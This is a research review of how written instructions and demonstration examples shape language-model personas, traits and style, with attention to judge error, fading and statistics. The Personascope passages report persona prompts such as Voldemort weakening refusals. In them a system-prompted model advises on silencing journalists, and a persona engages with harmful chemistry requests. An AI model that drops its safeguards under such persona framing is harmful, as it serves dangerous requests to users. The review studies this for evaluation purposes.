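
*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which epidemiologists have long used for imperfect diagnostic tests. In the paper's example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so a raw score of 30% corresponds to a true rate of zero. An interval narrower than ten points would require about 200 human labels for this judge, even with unlimited test replies.

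Estimating q₁ and q₀ once and using them for every condition can give the wrong answer. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this, though it compares models rather than prompts. It summarises a judge's accuracy as J = q₁ + q₀ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. In the paper's case study, using one set of error rates for both models produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign.

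Prompts could cause the same problem. Suppose (with invented numbers) that true adoption is 50% under both the instruction and the demonstrations, but the instruction leads to long replies and the demonstrations to short ones, and the judge sometimes misses compliments in the long ones. Its sensitivity is 0.95 for both, but its specificity is 0.95 for short replies and 0.80 for long ones. The judge then reports 50% adoption for the demonstrations and 57.5% for the instruction. The human-labelled sample therefore has to include enough replies from every condition to check whether the judge's error rates differ between them.

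### Whether the disposition lasts

A user may ask the question of interest fifty turns into a conversation, long after the prompt. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that models follow instructions less as a conversation goes on. Two copies of a chat model talked to each other for eight rounds, each under its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." At each round, the researchers replaced one copy's message with a probe question and used a program to score the other's answer. In 200 such conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its prompt.

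The model also gradually took on the *other* copy's instruction. It had never seen that instruction, only messages that followed it, which are close to what this comparison calls demonstrations. So within one conversation, a written instruction lost influence while examples of a different disposition gained it. The two didn't get equal exposure, though, because the instruction appeared once and the examples kept coming. Li and colleagues also measured a smaller LLaMA model's attention to its system prompt. Attention dropped between turns and stayed roughly level within them, and they offered this decay as a possible cause of the instruction's fading influence.

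Newer models have the same problem. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven of them, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, the personas of eight fictional characters and kept each conversation going for over 100 rounds. The models became less faithful to the characters, and the decline was larger when users brought ordinary tasks than when they asked the character about itself. Their replies came to resemble those they gave with no persona. The conversations still fit within the models' context windows; the longest was 110,000 tokens, and the model holding it could take 262,000. *DIAL* (2026) reports that the effect of prompting faded over ten turns of unrelated requests, with its score falling to 0.64 in later turns. A steering method trained with earlier turns in context stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 on the same measure.

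The model's default behaviour also drifts. Lu and colleagues ran conversations of up to 15 turns without a system prompt and tracked the model's internal activations along the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates its usual character from other roles. The model stayed near its usual character when users wanted help with code or writing, and moved away when they talked about emotional troubles or whether the AI was self-aware. The latest user message predicted the model's position on this axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but hardly predicted the change from its previous reply (R² of 0.10). An experimenter should therefore run the "neither" condition at every conversation length too, and use the same later topics in all four conditions, so that the effect of a change of topic isn't mistaken for fading.

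No published study appears to have compared how fast instructions and demonstrations fade. The closest is *Retcon* (Kogan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which asked a Gemini model to write at a given level of English after 0 to 20 earlier turns. With instructions alone, the mean squared error was 1.62, counting each difficulty level as one unit. Adding example conversations reduced it to 0.66 at best. But *Retcon* restated the instruction just before every reply, so it could not fade, and pooled the results over all conversation lengths. The examples also contained instructions, so the study compared instructions alone with a mix of instructions and demonstrations.

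*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) gives some reason to expect the effect of demonstrations to last. It describes agents that began a navigation task with either an efficient example or one that went in circles. The example influenced them throughout the task, even after the program had dropped it from the context, because the agents kept imitating their own earlier moves. A disposition started by an instruction could last in the same way, since every review without praise becomes an example for the next one. If so, a review that lapsed into praise would also become an example of the default behavior.

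A fair test of fading would have two versions. In one, the experimenter inserts the same prewritten neutral exchanges between the prompt and the test question in every condition, which isolates the effect of distance. In the other, the model's own replies stay in the conversation, as they would in ordinary use. Generating a new long conversation for each question would take a lot of compute, so Luz de Araujo and colleagues cut each finished conversation at ten points and asked all the test questions after each cut. The two prompts should also start from about the same adoption rate, because a fall from 95% to 85% is hard to compare with a fall from 50% to 40%. The experimenter can match the starting rates by varying the number of demonstrations.

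### Calculating the interaction

Suppose the four basic conditions produce these invented adoption rates:

| Condition | Adoption | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| Instruction | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| Demonstrations | 30% | 3 to 7 | −0.85 |
| Hybrid | 85% | 17 to 3 | 1.73 |

The instruction adds 45 percentage points to the 5% baseline, and the demonstrations add 25. If the effects were additive, the hybrid would reach 5 + 45 + 25 = 75%. It reaches 85%, so the interaction is +10 points and the two kinds of prompt seem to reinforce each other.

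In log-odds, the instruction adds 2.94 and the demonstrations add 2.10. The predicted log-odds for the hybrid are therefore −2.94 + 2.94 + 2.10 = 2.10, or 89%. The hybrid falls short of that, and the interaction is 1.73 − 0 + 0.85 − 2.94 = −0.36, so the sign of the interaction depends on the scale.

The right scale depends on the question. Percentage points are suited to estimating how many more users will get a strict review. Log-odds are suited to testing whether instructions and demonstrations act as separate pieces of evidence, as in the belief-updating account. Dong and colleagues also treat a prompt's effect as a difference in logits, though for single tokens rather than whole replies. Percentage points can also give impossible predictions when adoption is high. If the instruction alone reached 80% and the demonstrations alone 60%, adding their effects would predict 135%. The experimenter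 should choose the scale and record it before looking at the results. The choice can be ignored only in extreme cases. For example, if the hybrid had scored 45%, below the instruction alone, the interaction would be negative on any scale that rises with adoption.

Judge errors matter more here than for a simple comparison. If the judge is right about 95% of adopting replies and 95% of the others in every condition, the measured rates would be 9.5%, 50%, 32% and 81.5%. The interaction would shrink from +10 to +9 in percentage points, but it would nearly disappear in log-odds, going from −0.36 to −0.02, because a few false positives in the "neither" condition nearly double its small adoption rate. The experimenter therefore has to correct the rates before converting them to log-odds. If the corrected rate in "neither" is zero or below, its log-odds are undefined, and the experimenter can only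 report the interaction in percentage points.

### Sampling and intervals

With 200 independent replies per condition, the 95% interval for this interaction would run from about −1 to +21 percentage points, or from −1.21 to +0.49 in log-odds. Both intervals include zero. If the estimates stayed the same, excluding zero would take about 240 replies per condition in percentage points and about 1,100 in log-odds. More than half of the uncertainty in log-odds comes from the "neither" condition, so adding replies there would narrow that interval the most.

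Those calculations treat every reply as independent, but ten replies to the same cover letter are likely to succeed or fail together. If the correlation among them is 0.3, then 200 replies to 20 texts carry about as much information as 54 replies to 54 different texts. Adding new texts is therefore more useful than sampling more replies to the same ones. The texts should also cover several topics, since an average can hide a disposition that shows on only one. Zhao and colleagues counted a behaviour as a trait only if it distinguished models in a similar way across tasks, with an average correlation of at least 0.3.

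The wording of the instruction needs sampling for the same reason, and so does the set of demonstrations. For the instruction condition, the standard error of the adoption rate is roughly

SE² = σ²(wordings)/W + σ²(texts)/T + σ²(replies)/n

where W, T and n are the numbers of wordings, texts and replies, and each σ is the standard deviation from that source. Suppose that adoption varies between equally good wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points. An experimenter who tests one wording then has a standard error of at least 10 points as an estimate of what such instructions do, even after a million replies. Five wordings bring that part down to 4.5 points and twenty to 2.2. For the demonstrations, the number of separately written sets takes the place of W. Reshuffling the same eight reviews doesn't count as a new set.

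A bootstrap can turn all this into an interval. It imitates repeating the experiment by drawing new samples from the data again and again:

1. Draw texts at random with replacement, as many as there were, and keep each text's replies from all four conditions together. Much of the variation between texts then cancels out of the differences.
2. Draw instruction wordings and demonstration sets in the same way, using the same draws for the hybrid as for the separate conditions.
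3. Draw from the human-labelled replies within each condition and re-estimate the judge's error rates.
4. Correct the four adoption rates and compute the interaction on the chosen scale.
5. Repeat about 2,000 times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

Han and colleagues ran 2,000 rounds of a clustered bootstrap, redrawing whole traits or tasks instead of single answers. Fiedler redrew test items in pairs when comparing two models and redrew the human-labelled items separately. With only a few wordings or sets, the interval will be too narrow, so ten of each is safer than three.

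The main alternative is a mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates the effects of the conditions together with the variation between texts, wordings and sets:

log-odds(adoption) = β₀ + β₁·I + β₂·D + β₃·I·D + text + I·wording + D·set

I is 1 if the prompt contains the instruction and D is 1 if it contains the demonstrations, so β₃ is the interaction. This works well when not every text is paired with every wording. But β₃ describes the interaction for a given text, wording and set, and it will generally differ from the −0.36 computed from pooled rates, because averaging probabilities gives a different result from averaging log-odds. The experimenter should decide which to report when choosing the scale.

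## Personas and personality traits: what the comparisons found

A persona prompt can change what a model calls itself, how it behaves, or both. *Personascope*, which Berczi, Kim and colleagues released in June 2026 as a work in progress, scores the two separately. On GPT-4.1, a two-sentence system prompt scored far higher than 32 examples on both measures. But the two prompts gave the model very different information, so the result doesn't yet show that instructions are generally stronger than demonstrations.

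### Identity and values in Personascope

Personascope tests each combination of model, persona and method on 30 items, each a question or short conversation with a rubric. A judge, GPT-4.1, sorts the replies into the rubric's categories, and the item's score is the share of replies in the target category. Some items, such as personality questionnaires, are recorded but don't count toward the two overall scores, which range from 0 to 1.

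*Persona-adoption depth* has five components, which measure how often the model introduces itself as the persona, how often it avoids saying that it is an AI, how rarely it admits to playing a part, whether it stays in role under pressure, and whether it puts the persona ahead of its job as an assistant. In one pressure test, the user asks the model to step out of any character and say who it actually is.

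*Value drift* has six components. Two use harmful requests, such as how to make a dangerous gas at home, and measure the fall in refusals and how often the model engages with the request in the persona's voice. A third uses a nine-turn conversation that tests the model's moral limits on the third and ninth turns. Two more use open questions about values, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The last measures whether the persona claims knowledge it could not have, as when Voldemort says he has mastered Python.

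Value drift therefore measures harm almost entirely. The Marie Curie persona scored close to zero even when a model adopted it deeply, and a persona that made a model more frugal or more devout would also score low. The drift and adoption scores also overlap, because at least two of the drift components require the model to speak as the persona. This may partly explain why no combination in the study had high drift and low adoption.

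Berczi and colleagues tested the personas of Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Curie on GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. The examples were questions and answers about the persona's life. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Voldemort and Stalin personas. The table gives the results for Voldemort on GPT-4.1.

| Method | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical examples | 0.48 | 0.09 |
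| Fine-tuning that ties the persona to a tag, tag present | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Two-sentence system prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort, but they reacted differently when the user asked how a leader can silence critical journalists. The version with examples refused to help. The version with the system prompt admired the question and recommended turning the public against the journalists.

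Berczi and colleagues also describe a long conversation in which the model with the Voldemort system prompt refused to help with dangerous chemistry on the third turn, then gave advice on suppressing the press on the ninth. They present this as the model's limits gradually eroding. But the request on the ninth turn was milder, and the same persona had given similar advice when they simply asked about journalists. A better test would make the same request on both turns.

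### What the order to stay in character adds

Besides naming the persona, the system prompt told the model to speak in Voldemort's voice and answer all later questions in character. Berczi and colleagues reran the test with four other wordings.

| System prompt | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| Original: name, voice, and answers in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Roleplay as Voldemort for the rest of the conversation | 0.96 | 0.56 |
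| Respond as Voldemort and remain in character | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Adopt the persona and answer as he would | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |

The bare name produced most of the adoption that the original system prompt did, but only 28% of the drift. The original system prompt produced 0.51 more adoption and 0.55 more drift than the 32 examples, while the bare name produced 0.37 and 0.09 more. Most of the system prompt's advantage in adoption therefore remains without the order to act the part, but most of its advantage in drift depends on that order, which the examples did not contain.

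Berczi and colleagues attribute the drift to the clause about answering in character. The prompt that gives only the name also lacks the request for Voldemort's voice, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two. But the prompt that only asked for roleplay produced nearly as much drift as the original, which suggests that any clear instruction to play the character is enough.

The order to stay in character may also raise the adoption score partly because the model is being obedient. Developers train models to favour the system message, so a model told there to stay in character may do so even when the user asks it to stop. A model that has seen only biographical examples has no such order to follow, so it can reasonably stop when the user asks. Berczi and colleagues found that models did easily drop personas based on plain examples, which would be an advantage for many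 products.

Persona adoption and harmful values also did not go together in "Spiral", a persona that other people had discovered. A short seed prompt gets GPT-4o to speak as this character, which has a peculiar voice. Spiral scored 0.81 for adoption, but refused all 40 harmful requests and scored 96 and 94 out of 100 for alignment on the two sets of questions about values. So a model can deeply adopt a persona without behaving harmfully, and an experimenter who measures only adoption or only behaviour will miss this.

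### How far to trust the scores

The wording of the test questions affected the results as much as the wording of some prompts did. When Berczi and colleagues switched from leading questions to open ones, the rate at which the Voldemort persona rationalised his claims in character fell from 0.94 to 0.55. For personas tied to a tag, the rate at which the model acknowledged playing a part fell from 0.95 to 0.45. A fine-tuned model described the assistant as the persona's subordinate in 80% of replies to a leading question, but in none of the replies to an open one. The overall scores all use the open questions.

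The samples were small. Most combinations had eight replies per question, and the four versions of Voldemort in the first table had 32. If a model's true rate of target replies is 50%, its measured rate has a standard error of about 18 percentage points with eight independent replies and 9 with 32. The overall scores are steadier because they combine several items, but small differences between personas or models could easily be noise. The published intervals also leave out variation between wordings, which can be large, as it was for the bare name.

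Using Claude Haiku 4.5 as a second judge produced similar results for the four Voldemort versions of GPT-4.1. Adoption scores changed by at most 0.01. Drift was 0.58 for the system prompt and 0.12 for the examples, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.55 to 0.46. The ranking is therefore fairly reliable for this persona on this model, but it is much less clear what the ranking measures.

### Harmless facts about a harmful person

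Biographical examples can change a model's values more than the Voldemort result suggests. Berczi and colleagues built Personascope on their earlier experiment, in which they gave models harmless facts about Adolf Hitler. In one example, the speaker is asked where he was born and answers that it was in Austria, near the German border. Other facts concerned music or daily habits. No single fact identified him or expressed a political view.

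They then asked five questions about identity and five about values, starting a new conversation each time and collecting 20 replies to each question. On Llama 3.3 70B, the share of replies in which the model answered as Hitler rose in a sigmoid curve, with its midpoint at around six facts. The belief-updating formula fits this curve well. GPT-4.1 followed a similar curve but levelled off at about 90%.

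Answers to the unrelated questions about values became worse at the same time. With 32 facts, Llama's alignment score fell to between 20 and 30 out of 100. GPT-4.1's fell only to between 70 and 80, although it claimed the identity almost as often. The size of the drop also depended heavily on the choice of questions. In a separate comparison on Llama, the score fell from about 92 to 53 on the original five questions, but only from 91 to 74 on a set of 38. The persona made little difference on many of the added questions, particularly those on AI and society.

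Examples can therefore produce more drift than they did when GPT-4.1 played Voldemort. The low drift in that case may reflect how well GPT-4.1 keeps its values while playing a part. It may also reflect the persona, since Llama's results with the Voldemort examples looked broadly similar.

The model could also learn from examples alone when to use the persona, a condition that an instruction can state in a few words. The prompt mixed tagged facts about Hitler with an equal number of untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant. When the test question had the tags, the model almost always answered as Hitler. Without them, it stayed closer to the assistant. Moving the tags to the assistant's answers reversed the pattern, so the tags had no special meaning of their own.

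Demonstrations can also weaken a persona. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the facts about Hitler and then gave it examples in which an AI assistant answered as itself. After two rounds of fine-tuning, when the model claimed to be Hitler in 71% of replies, these examples recovered 68% of the lost alignment. After five rounds, when it claimed to be Hitler in 99% of replies, they recovered only 14%.

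The researchers tried three other datasets from earlier work on fine-tuning, which contained German cities, Israeli dishes and the names of birds. None of them produced a persona with up to 90 examples in the context. Facts about US presidents did somewhat better, with 40% to 60% of replies related to presidents after 32 examples. The researchers think the model needs a coherent character, well represented in its training data, that would account for the examples, and lists of dishes and birds don't clearly point to one.

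This explanation limits how far the results extend to other dispositions. A reviewer who leads with the main fault is not a famous character, so facts about such a reviewer's life would probably have little effect. But demonstration reviews show the behaviour directly, so the model can copy it without recognising anyone.

### Why models differ

Claude Haiku 4.5's persona changed little in Berczi and colleagues' tests. With the Voldemort system prompt, its adoption depth was 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama 3.3 70B. It identified itself as Voldemort at a rate of 0.43, compared with 0.95 for GPT-4.1. Biographical examples had even less effect. It rarely refused the identity questions, but it usually answered them as an assistant.

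Claude also adopted the other three personas only shallowly. Since one of them was Marie Curie, an aversion to villains can't be the whole explanation. Berczi and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's character and safety training makes its models resist personas in general, but they did not test this.

A model that resists one persona may readily adopt another. The experiments with biographical facts included the Terminator, who is a killer in the film set in 1984 and a protector in the one set in 1995. With the earlier date in the prompt, about 30% of Llama's replies were evil after 32 examples. GPT-4.1 reached about 44% after a single example and levelled off between 70% and 79%, although it had kept its values much better than Llama in the Hitler persona. With the later date, the rates for both models stayed between 2% and 8%. Among the open models, Llama was the quickest to adopt Hitler's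 identity, Qwen3 Next 80B was slower, and GPT-OSS 120B resisted the most.

Training can almost completely remove the effect of biographical examples. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 44 personas on Gemma-3-27B, including historical villains, fictional villains and harmless cultural figures. They trained the model on 200 prompts containing facts about Hitler, so that its answer or internal state would match the one it produced for the same question without the facts. They also mixed in 200 ordinary tasks to preserve its abilities.

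Two of the four training methods stopped the model from adopting any of the personas' identities, including those of 43 personas that had not appeared in training. A method that trained the model to reproduce its ordinary replies kept its alignment intact, but one that matched its internal activations worsened its alignment on harmless personas. The tests were brief, with two questions about identity, two about values and three replies to each, but a complete effect across so many personas is unlikely to be due to chance.

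This makes it risky to attribute a weak result to the demonstrations themselves. Training a model in this way would make biographical examples look useless and, if it didn't change how the model responds to system prompts, would also make instructions look much stronger by comparison. An experimenter who finds a large gap on one model therefore needs to repeat the comparison on models from other developers.

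### The Big Five by name and by example

A second comparison of the two kinds of prompt uses the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared an instruction with ten demonstrations for high and low levels of each trait. The instruction was one sentence of the form "You are a person with high extraversion." The demonstrations came from a dataset of 100,000 short dialogues, which the researchers generated with the help of models trained on Facebook posts by people with known trait scores.

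They scored the prompts with two questionnaires, the 44-item BFI and a 120-item version of the IPIP-NEO. Both give scores from 1 to 5. A successful prompt should bring the score close to 5 when the target is a high level of the trait and close to 1 when it is a low level. The table shows averages over the five traits.

| Model | Questionnaire | Instruction, high / low | Demonstrations, high / low |
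|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | BFI | 5.0 / 1.6 | 4.1 / 2.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | IPIP-NEO | 4.9 / 1.4 | 3.7 / 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | BFI | 4.9 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | IPIP-NEO | 4.7 / 1.8 | 3.8 / 3.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | BFI | 5.0 / 1.3 | 4.5 / 2.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | IPIP-NEO | 4.9 / 1.6 | 4.1 / 2.6 |

In every row, the distance between high and low was 1.8 to 3.6 times as large with the instruction as with demonstrations. Llama scored almost the same when a new set of examples was drawn each time, so an unlucky choice of examples doesn't seem to be the reason. The researchers could not test demonstrations on Llama-3-8B because it no longer gave usable answers to the questionnaire after ten examples.

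Demonstrations of *high* openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness lowered Llama-3-70B's BFI scores for those traits. Without any personality prompt, the model scored 4.4, 4.4 and 4.6, respectively. With the demonstrations, it scored 4.0, 4.0 and 4.4. Perhaps the examples sound like ordinary people, while the default assistant rates itself as unusually open, careful and kind.

Two graduate students compared 200 replies from the demonstration dataset with replies that Llama-3-70B had written when told to have the same trait. On average, they judged the dataset's reply more expressive of the trait in 50.3% of cases and less expressive in 10.0%. Yet a model shown ten of the dataset's replies scored lower on the questionnaires than a model given the instruction.

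This is likely because the questionnaires favour a prompt that names the trait. The demonstrations show a person thanking a friend for help, and the model has to infer how organised or nervous that person would rate themselves. Traits are also hard to tell apart in short replies. In one set of sample dialogues, the high-openness speaker and the low-neuroticism speaker both call the friend "a true friend".

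Li and colleagues noticed a related problem with a stronger instruction that listed adjectives for each trait. It brought Llama-3-70B to a perfect 5.0 and 1.0 on the BFI, but many of the adjectives also appear in the questionnaires. The researchers preferred the single sentence for their main comparison because it avoids this overlap. Unlike the demonstrations, though, it still names what the questionnaire measures.

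Replies in the dataset average about 55 tokens, so ten demonstrations take more than 500, while the instruction takes about ten. The demonstrations also came with a heading that described them as the responses of "people like you", so this condition included some instruction.

Instructions to adopt certain traits also lowered Llama-3-70B's mathematics scores. Across two benchmarks, the model averaged 59.8% with no personality prompt, 32.1% when instructed to have low conscientiousness and 29.1% when instructed to have high neuroticism. The researchers did not report the same test for demonstrations, so it is unknown whether those would lower scores less. Testing both methods would be useful for anyone who needs a persona with such a trait to remain accurate at mathematics.

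### Prompts that name the trait and show it

In a later study of the Big Five, *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared what they call in-context learning with fine-tuning and activation steering. They tested two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and used a classifier to detect whether the replies showed the target trait. The study can look like evidence for demonstrations.

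The in-context prompt combined demonstrations with an instruction. It showed examples of all five traits, each under its name, and then told the model to adopt the target trait "strongly and clearly". Only one of the five sets showed the target trait, so without the instruction, nothing in the prompt would have indicated which set to follow.

The table shows how much each method raised the classifier's score for the trait, which runs from 0 to 1.

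| Model and method | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Openness | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, hybrid prompt | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-2, fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-2, steering | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3, hybrid prompt | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3, fine-tuning | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.84 |

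Handa and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gives the strongest alignment with the trait. This is true of the average over all five traits, but only because of agreeableness. Over the other four, the prompt averages 0.73 on both models, while fine-tuning averages 0.68 on Gemma-2 and 0.70 on Llama-3. The gains in openness were small partly because the models were already so open that they had little room to improve.

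The prompt also did limited harm to general knowledge. On Gemma-2, it lowered MMLU accuracy by 6 to 8 percentage points, while steering lowered it by up to 45. These figures are good evidence for prompting over steering, but they don't show how much the examples contributed, because the study didn't test the instruction and the examples separately.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering with prompts such as "You are" followed by a description of the persona, over 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. A judge scored trait expression from 0 to 100. For personality traits the two methods were about equal, at 90.8 for steering and 87.9 for prompts. For public figures such as Alan Turing, prompts scored 89.1 and steering only 51.4, which offers a hint about why names work so well.

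Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't supply the knowledge that a particular identity requires. A name in a prompt lets the model draw on what it has learned about the person. If this is right, instructions should outperform demonstrations by more for famous people than for general traits. Neither this study nor Personascope tested this prediction, since one had no demonstrations and the other had no general traits.

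In their work on persona vectors, Chen and colleagues used system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and separately increased the number of examples that showed the trait. Before the model began its reply, they measured how far its activations pointed along the trait's vector. This measurement predicted how strongly the reply would show the trait. So a detector built from descriptions of a trait can, at least for some traits, also detect a shift caused by examples. Much of the measurement's predictive power came from distinguishing very different prompts, and it predicted less well among similar ones. The experiment tested monitoring, and did not match the system prompts and examples for strength, length or information.

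### Whether instructions are really stronger

Instructions worked better in both Personascope and *BIG5-CHAT*, which used quite different tests and covered six models between them. This is reasonable evidence that, to get a chat model to play a well-known character or claim a familiar trait, a sentence naming the character or trait will usually work better than a set of biographical facts or everyday replies.

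A result from an older model counts against the broader claim that instructions are stronger than demonstrations. When Choi and Li tested Llama-2-7B, three examples randomly chosen from those that fit the persona worked much better than naming or describing it. Their examples had the same form as the test. Each showed the persona's verdict on a statement, and the model then had to judge another statement.

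The difference in form may explain why the studies disagree. Personascope's examples showed where a character was born and what he liked, while its test asked for advice on silencing journalists. *BIG5-CHAT* used chats between friends as examples and a questionnaire as the test. Neither set of examples showed the behaviour being tested, so the model had to work out what kind of person would give such replies and then what that person would do. The instruction made the first step unnecessary. Another possible explanation is that Llama-2-7B was poor at following instructions. The existing studies can't distinguish between these explanations, because no one seems to have tested both kinds of example on the same model.

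The mismatch in information also affects Sturgeon and colleagues' comparison. Their truth probe found a gap between false claims that the character would accept and false claims that he would reject, and this gap was wider with a system prompt than with 32 biographical facts. The probe tested beliefs typical of the character's era. The system prompt stated that era and the limits of his knowledge, whereas the model had to infer the era from the biographical facts.

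Differences in length between the prompts are a less serious problem for these studies than differences in information. The instructions were shorter than the sets of examples and still did better, so extra text can't explain their lead, although the length of the example sets may have hurt their results. Sturgeon and colleagues also ran two controls in which they replaced the biographical facts with neutral facts of the same length, and with facts shuffled together from different personas. Neither control produced the same gap on the truth probe, so the gap depends on facts that fit a single character.

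A few more conditions would make the comparison on Personascope's items much fairer. One could add the order to answer in character to the 32 facts, as well as to the bare name. With the name, adding that order and the request for a voice raised drift from 0.18 to 0.64. If the same additions also raised drift by 0.46 with the facts, it would go from 0.09 to 0.55, and most of the gap between the two kinds of prompt would disappear. Another condition could replace the facts with exchanges in which Voldemort gives ruthless advice on topics outside the test. Personascope has not yet tested such demonstrations of the disposition itself.

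The models are also dated. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 and its successors, Meta has moved from Llama 3 to Llama 4 and beyond, and Google has moved from Gemma 2 to later versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 is more recent, but Anthropic has since released newer generations of its larger models. Better instruction-following would favour system prompts, while training against personas, of the kind Gautam and colleagues tested, would weaken examples and perhaps system prompts too. The scores in this section can therefore help an experimenter choose which conditions to include, but the size of the effects would need to be measured again on a current model.

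## Writing style and voice: describing against showing

Much of the advantage of instructions in the persona studies came from naming someone the model already knew about. A model told to be Voldemort can draw on everything it has learned about him. It has learned nothing about a colleague named Ruth, so someone who wants replies in her style has to describe that style or show the model some of her writing.

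Instructions such as "short sentences" and "no praise" are easy to write down and for a judge to check. An individual's rhythm and word choice are much harder to describe. *PILOT* (Cisar, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) places function words, such as "the", "of" and "but", among the features of a person's writing that change least from topic to topic, yet hardly anyone could say how often they use these words.

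A description can also mention a habit without explaining how the writer uses it. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) recounts the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then sent emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists identified the impersonation because he used them for a different grammatical function than she did.

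### A stated and an unstated feature

Suppose that Ruth sends messages like these:

> Rang the garage twice; no answer.
>
> Checked the lease; nothing about pets.
>
> Tried the side gate; locked.

Someone describing Ruth's style might write the instruction "Answer in one short sentence with a semicolon." A model asked about a parcel could reply, "The parcel has not arrived yet; I will check again tomorrow." This follows the instruction but sounds nothing like Ruth. She leaves out "I", puts what she did before the semicolon, and gives the result after it in as few words as possible. A model that had seen her three messages might write, "Asked at the desk; no parcel."

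The rubric needs one question about the short sentence with a semicolon and another about the bare result after it. The instruction and the messages could score equally on the first question but very differently on the second.

Once someone has noticed Ruth's pattern, the experimenter can describe it in the instruction. If the longer instruction works as well as the messages, the messages had worked better only because they contained more information. If the messages still work better, they may contain other features nobody has noticed, or the model may follow this pattern more easily from examples than from a rule.

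Cisar and colleagues tried describing style in numbers. They had a model turn each of 25 personas into a profile of scores from 0 to 100 on features such as pronoun use and analytical thinking. They then prompted three models with the persona's description, the profile or both, without writing samples. The profile made replies to the same request more alike, but when the researchers grouped the replies by similarity, the groups hardly matched the personas in any condition. This is only weak evidence against the profile, because the groups followed the subject of the request too closely to reflect the persona much as well. Linguists who rated 588 replies without knowing the condition found no significant difference in quality, but they did not rate how well the replies captured each persona's voice.

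### Adding dialogue to a described character

An early comparison favoured showing the model how a character talks. *RoleLLM* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) tested three prompts for a GPT model on five Chinese characters. One prompt only described the character. The other two used five exchanges from the character's scripts, which a search program had chosen for their word overlap with the question. One presented the exchanges in a conventional few-shot format, and the other as separate user and assistant turns.

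GPT-4 then ranked the three replies to each question. The reply from the description came first 9.3% of the time, the one from the conventional few-shot prompt 29.8% and the one from the separate turns 63.3%. Their average ranks were 2.4, 1.9 and 1.5, respectively.

The winning prompt combined dialogue with a description of the character and an instruction to speak like them, so the result shows that adding dialogue improved on a description alone, but not that dialogue could replace the description. The large gap between the two few-shot prompts also suggests that format mattered, which is a reason to put demonstrations in real turns.

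The questions were about the characters' own knowledge and experiences, so the dialogue could have helped by supplying facts. Another of the paper's tests, which scored answers to such questions by their overlap with reference answers, makes this less likely. The GPT model scored 23.4 with the instruction alone and 23.6 with retrieved dialogue added. Overlap is a crude measure of knowledge, but the score would probably have risen more if the dialogue had supplied many facts.

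Wang and colleagues distinguish a character's set phrases from the character's syntax and tone. An instruction can list a pirate's "matey" and "ahoy", but his gruff manner is easier to show than to describe. GPT-4 gave only one overall ranking, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the dialogue improved the set phrases, the syntax and tone, or both.

### A task prompt against other characters' dialogue

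*Crafting a Good Prompt or Providing Exemplary Dialogues?* (Pu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) tested all four basic conditions on a related task. Each model received a description of a fictional character and part of a conversation in Chinese, and had to write the character's next line. The instruction was to write a detailed line of no more than 28 words that suited the character and sounded like face-to-face speech. The demonstrations were five dialogues by human writers.

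Those dialogues featured other characters, so they showed what good dialogue looks like rather than how this character talks. Every condition, including "neither", also contained the character's description, so the study compares ways of improving the writing once a description has set the persona.

A specially trained scoring model rated the lines from 0 to 1 for consistency with the character, logic, interest and natural speech.

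| Model | Neither | Instruction | Five demonstrations | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.147 | 0.191 | 0.160 | 0.222 |
| GPT-4 | 0.155 | 0.476 | 0.235 | 0.470 |
| Ernie | 0.345 | 0.519 | 0.487 | 0.544 |

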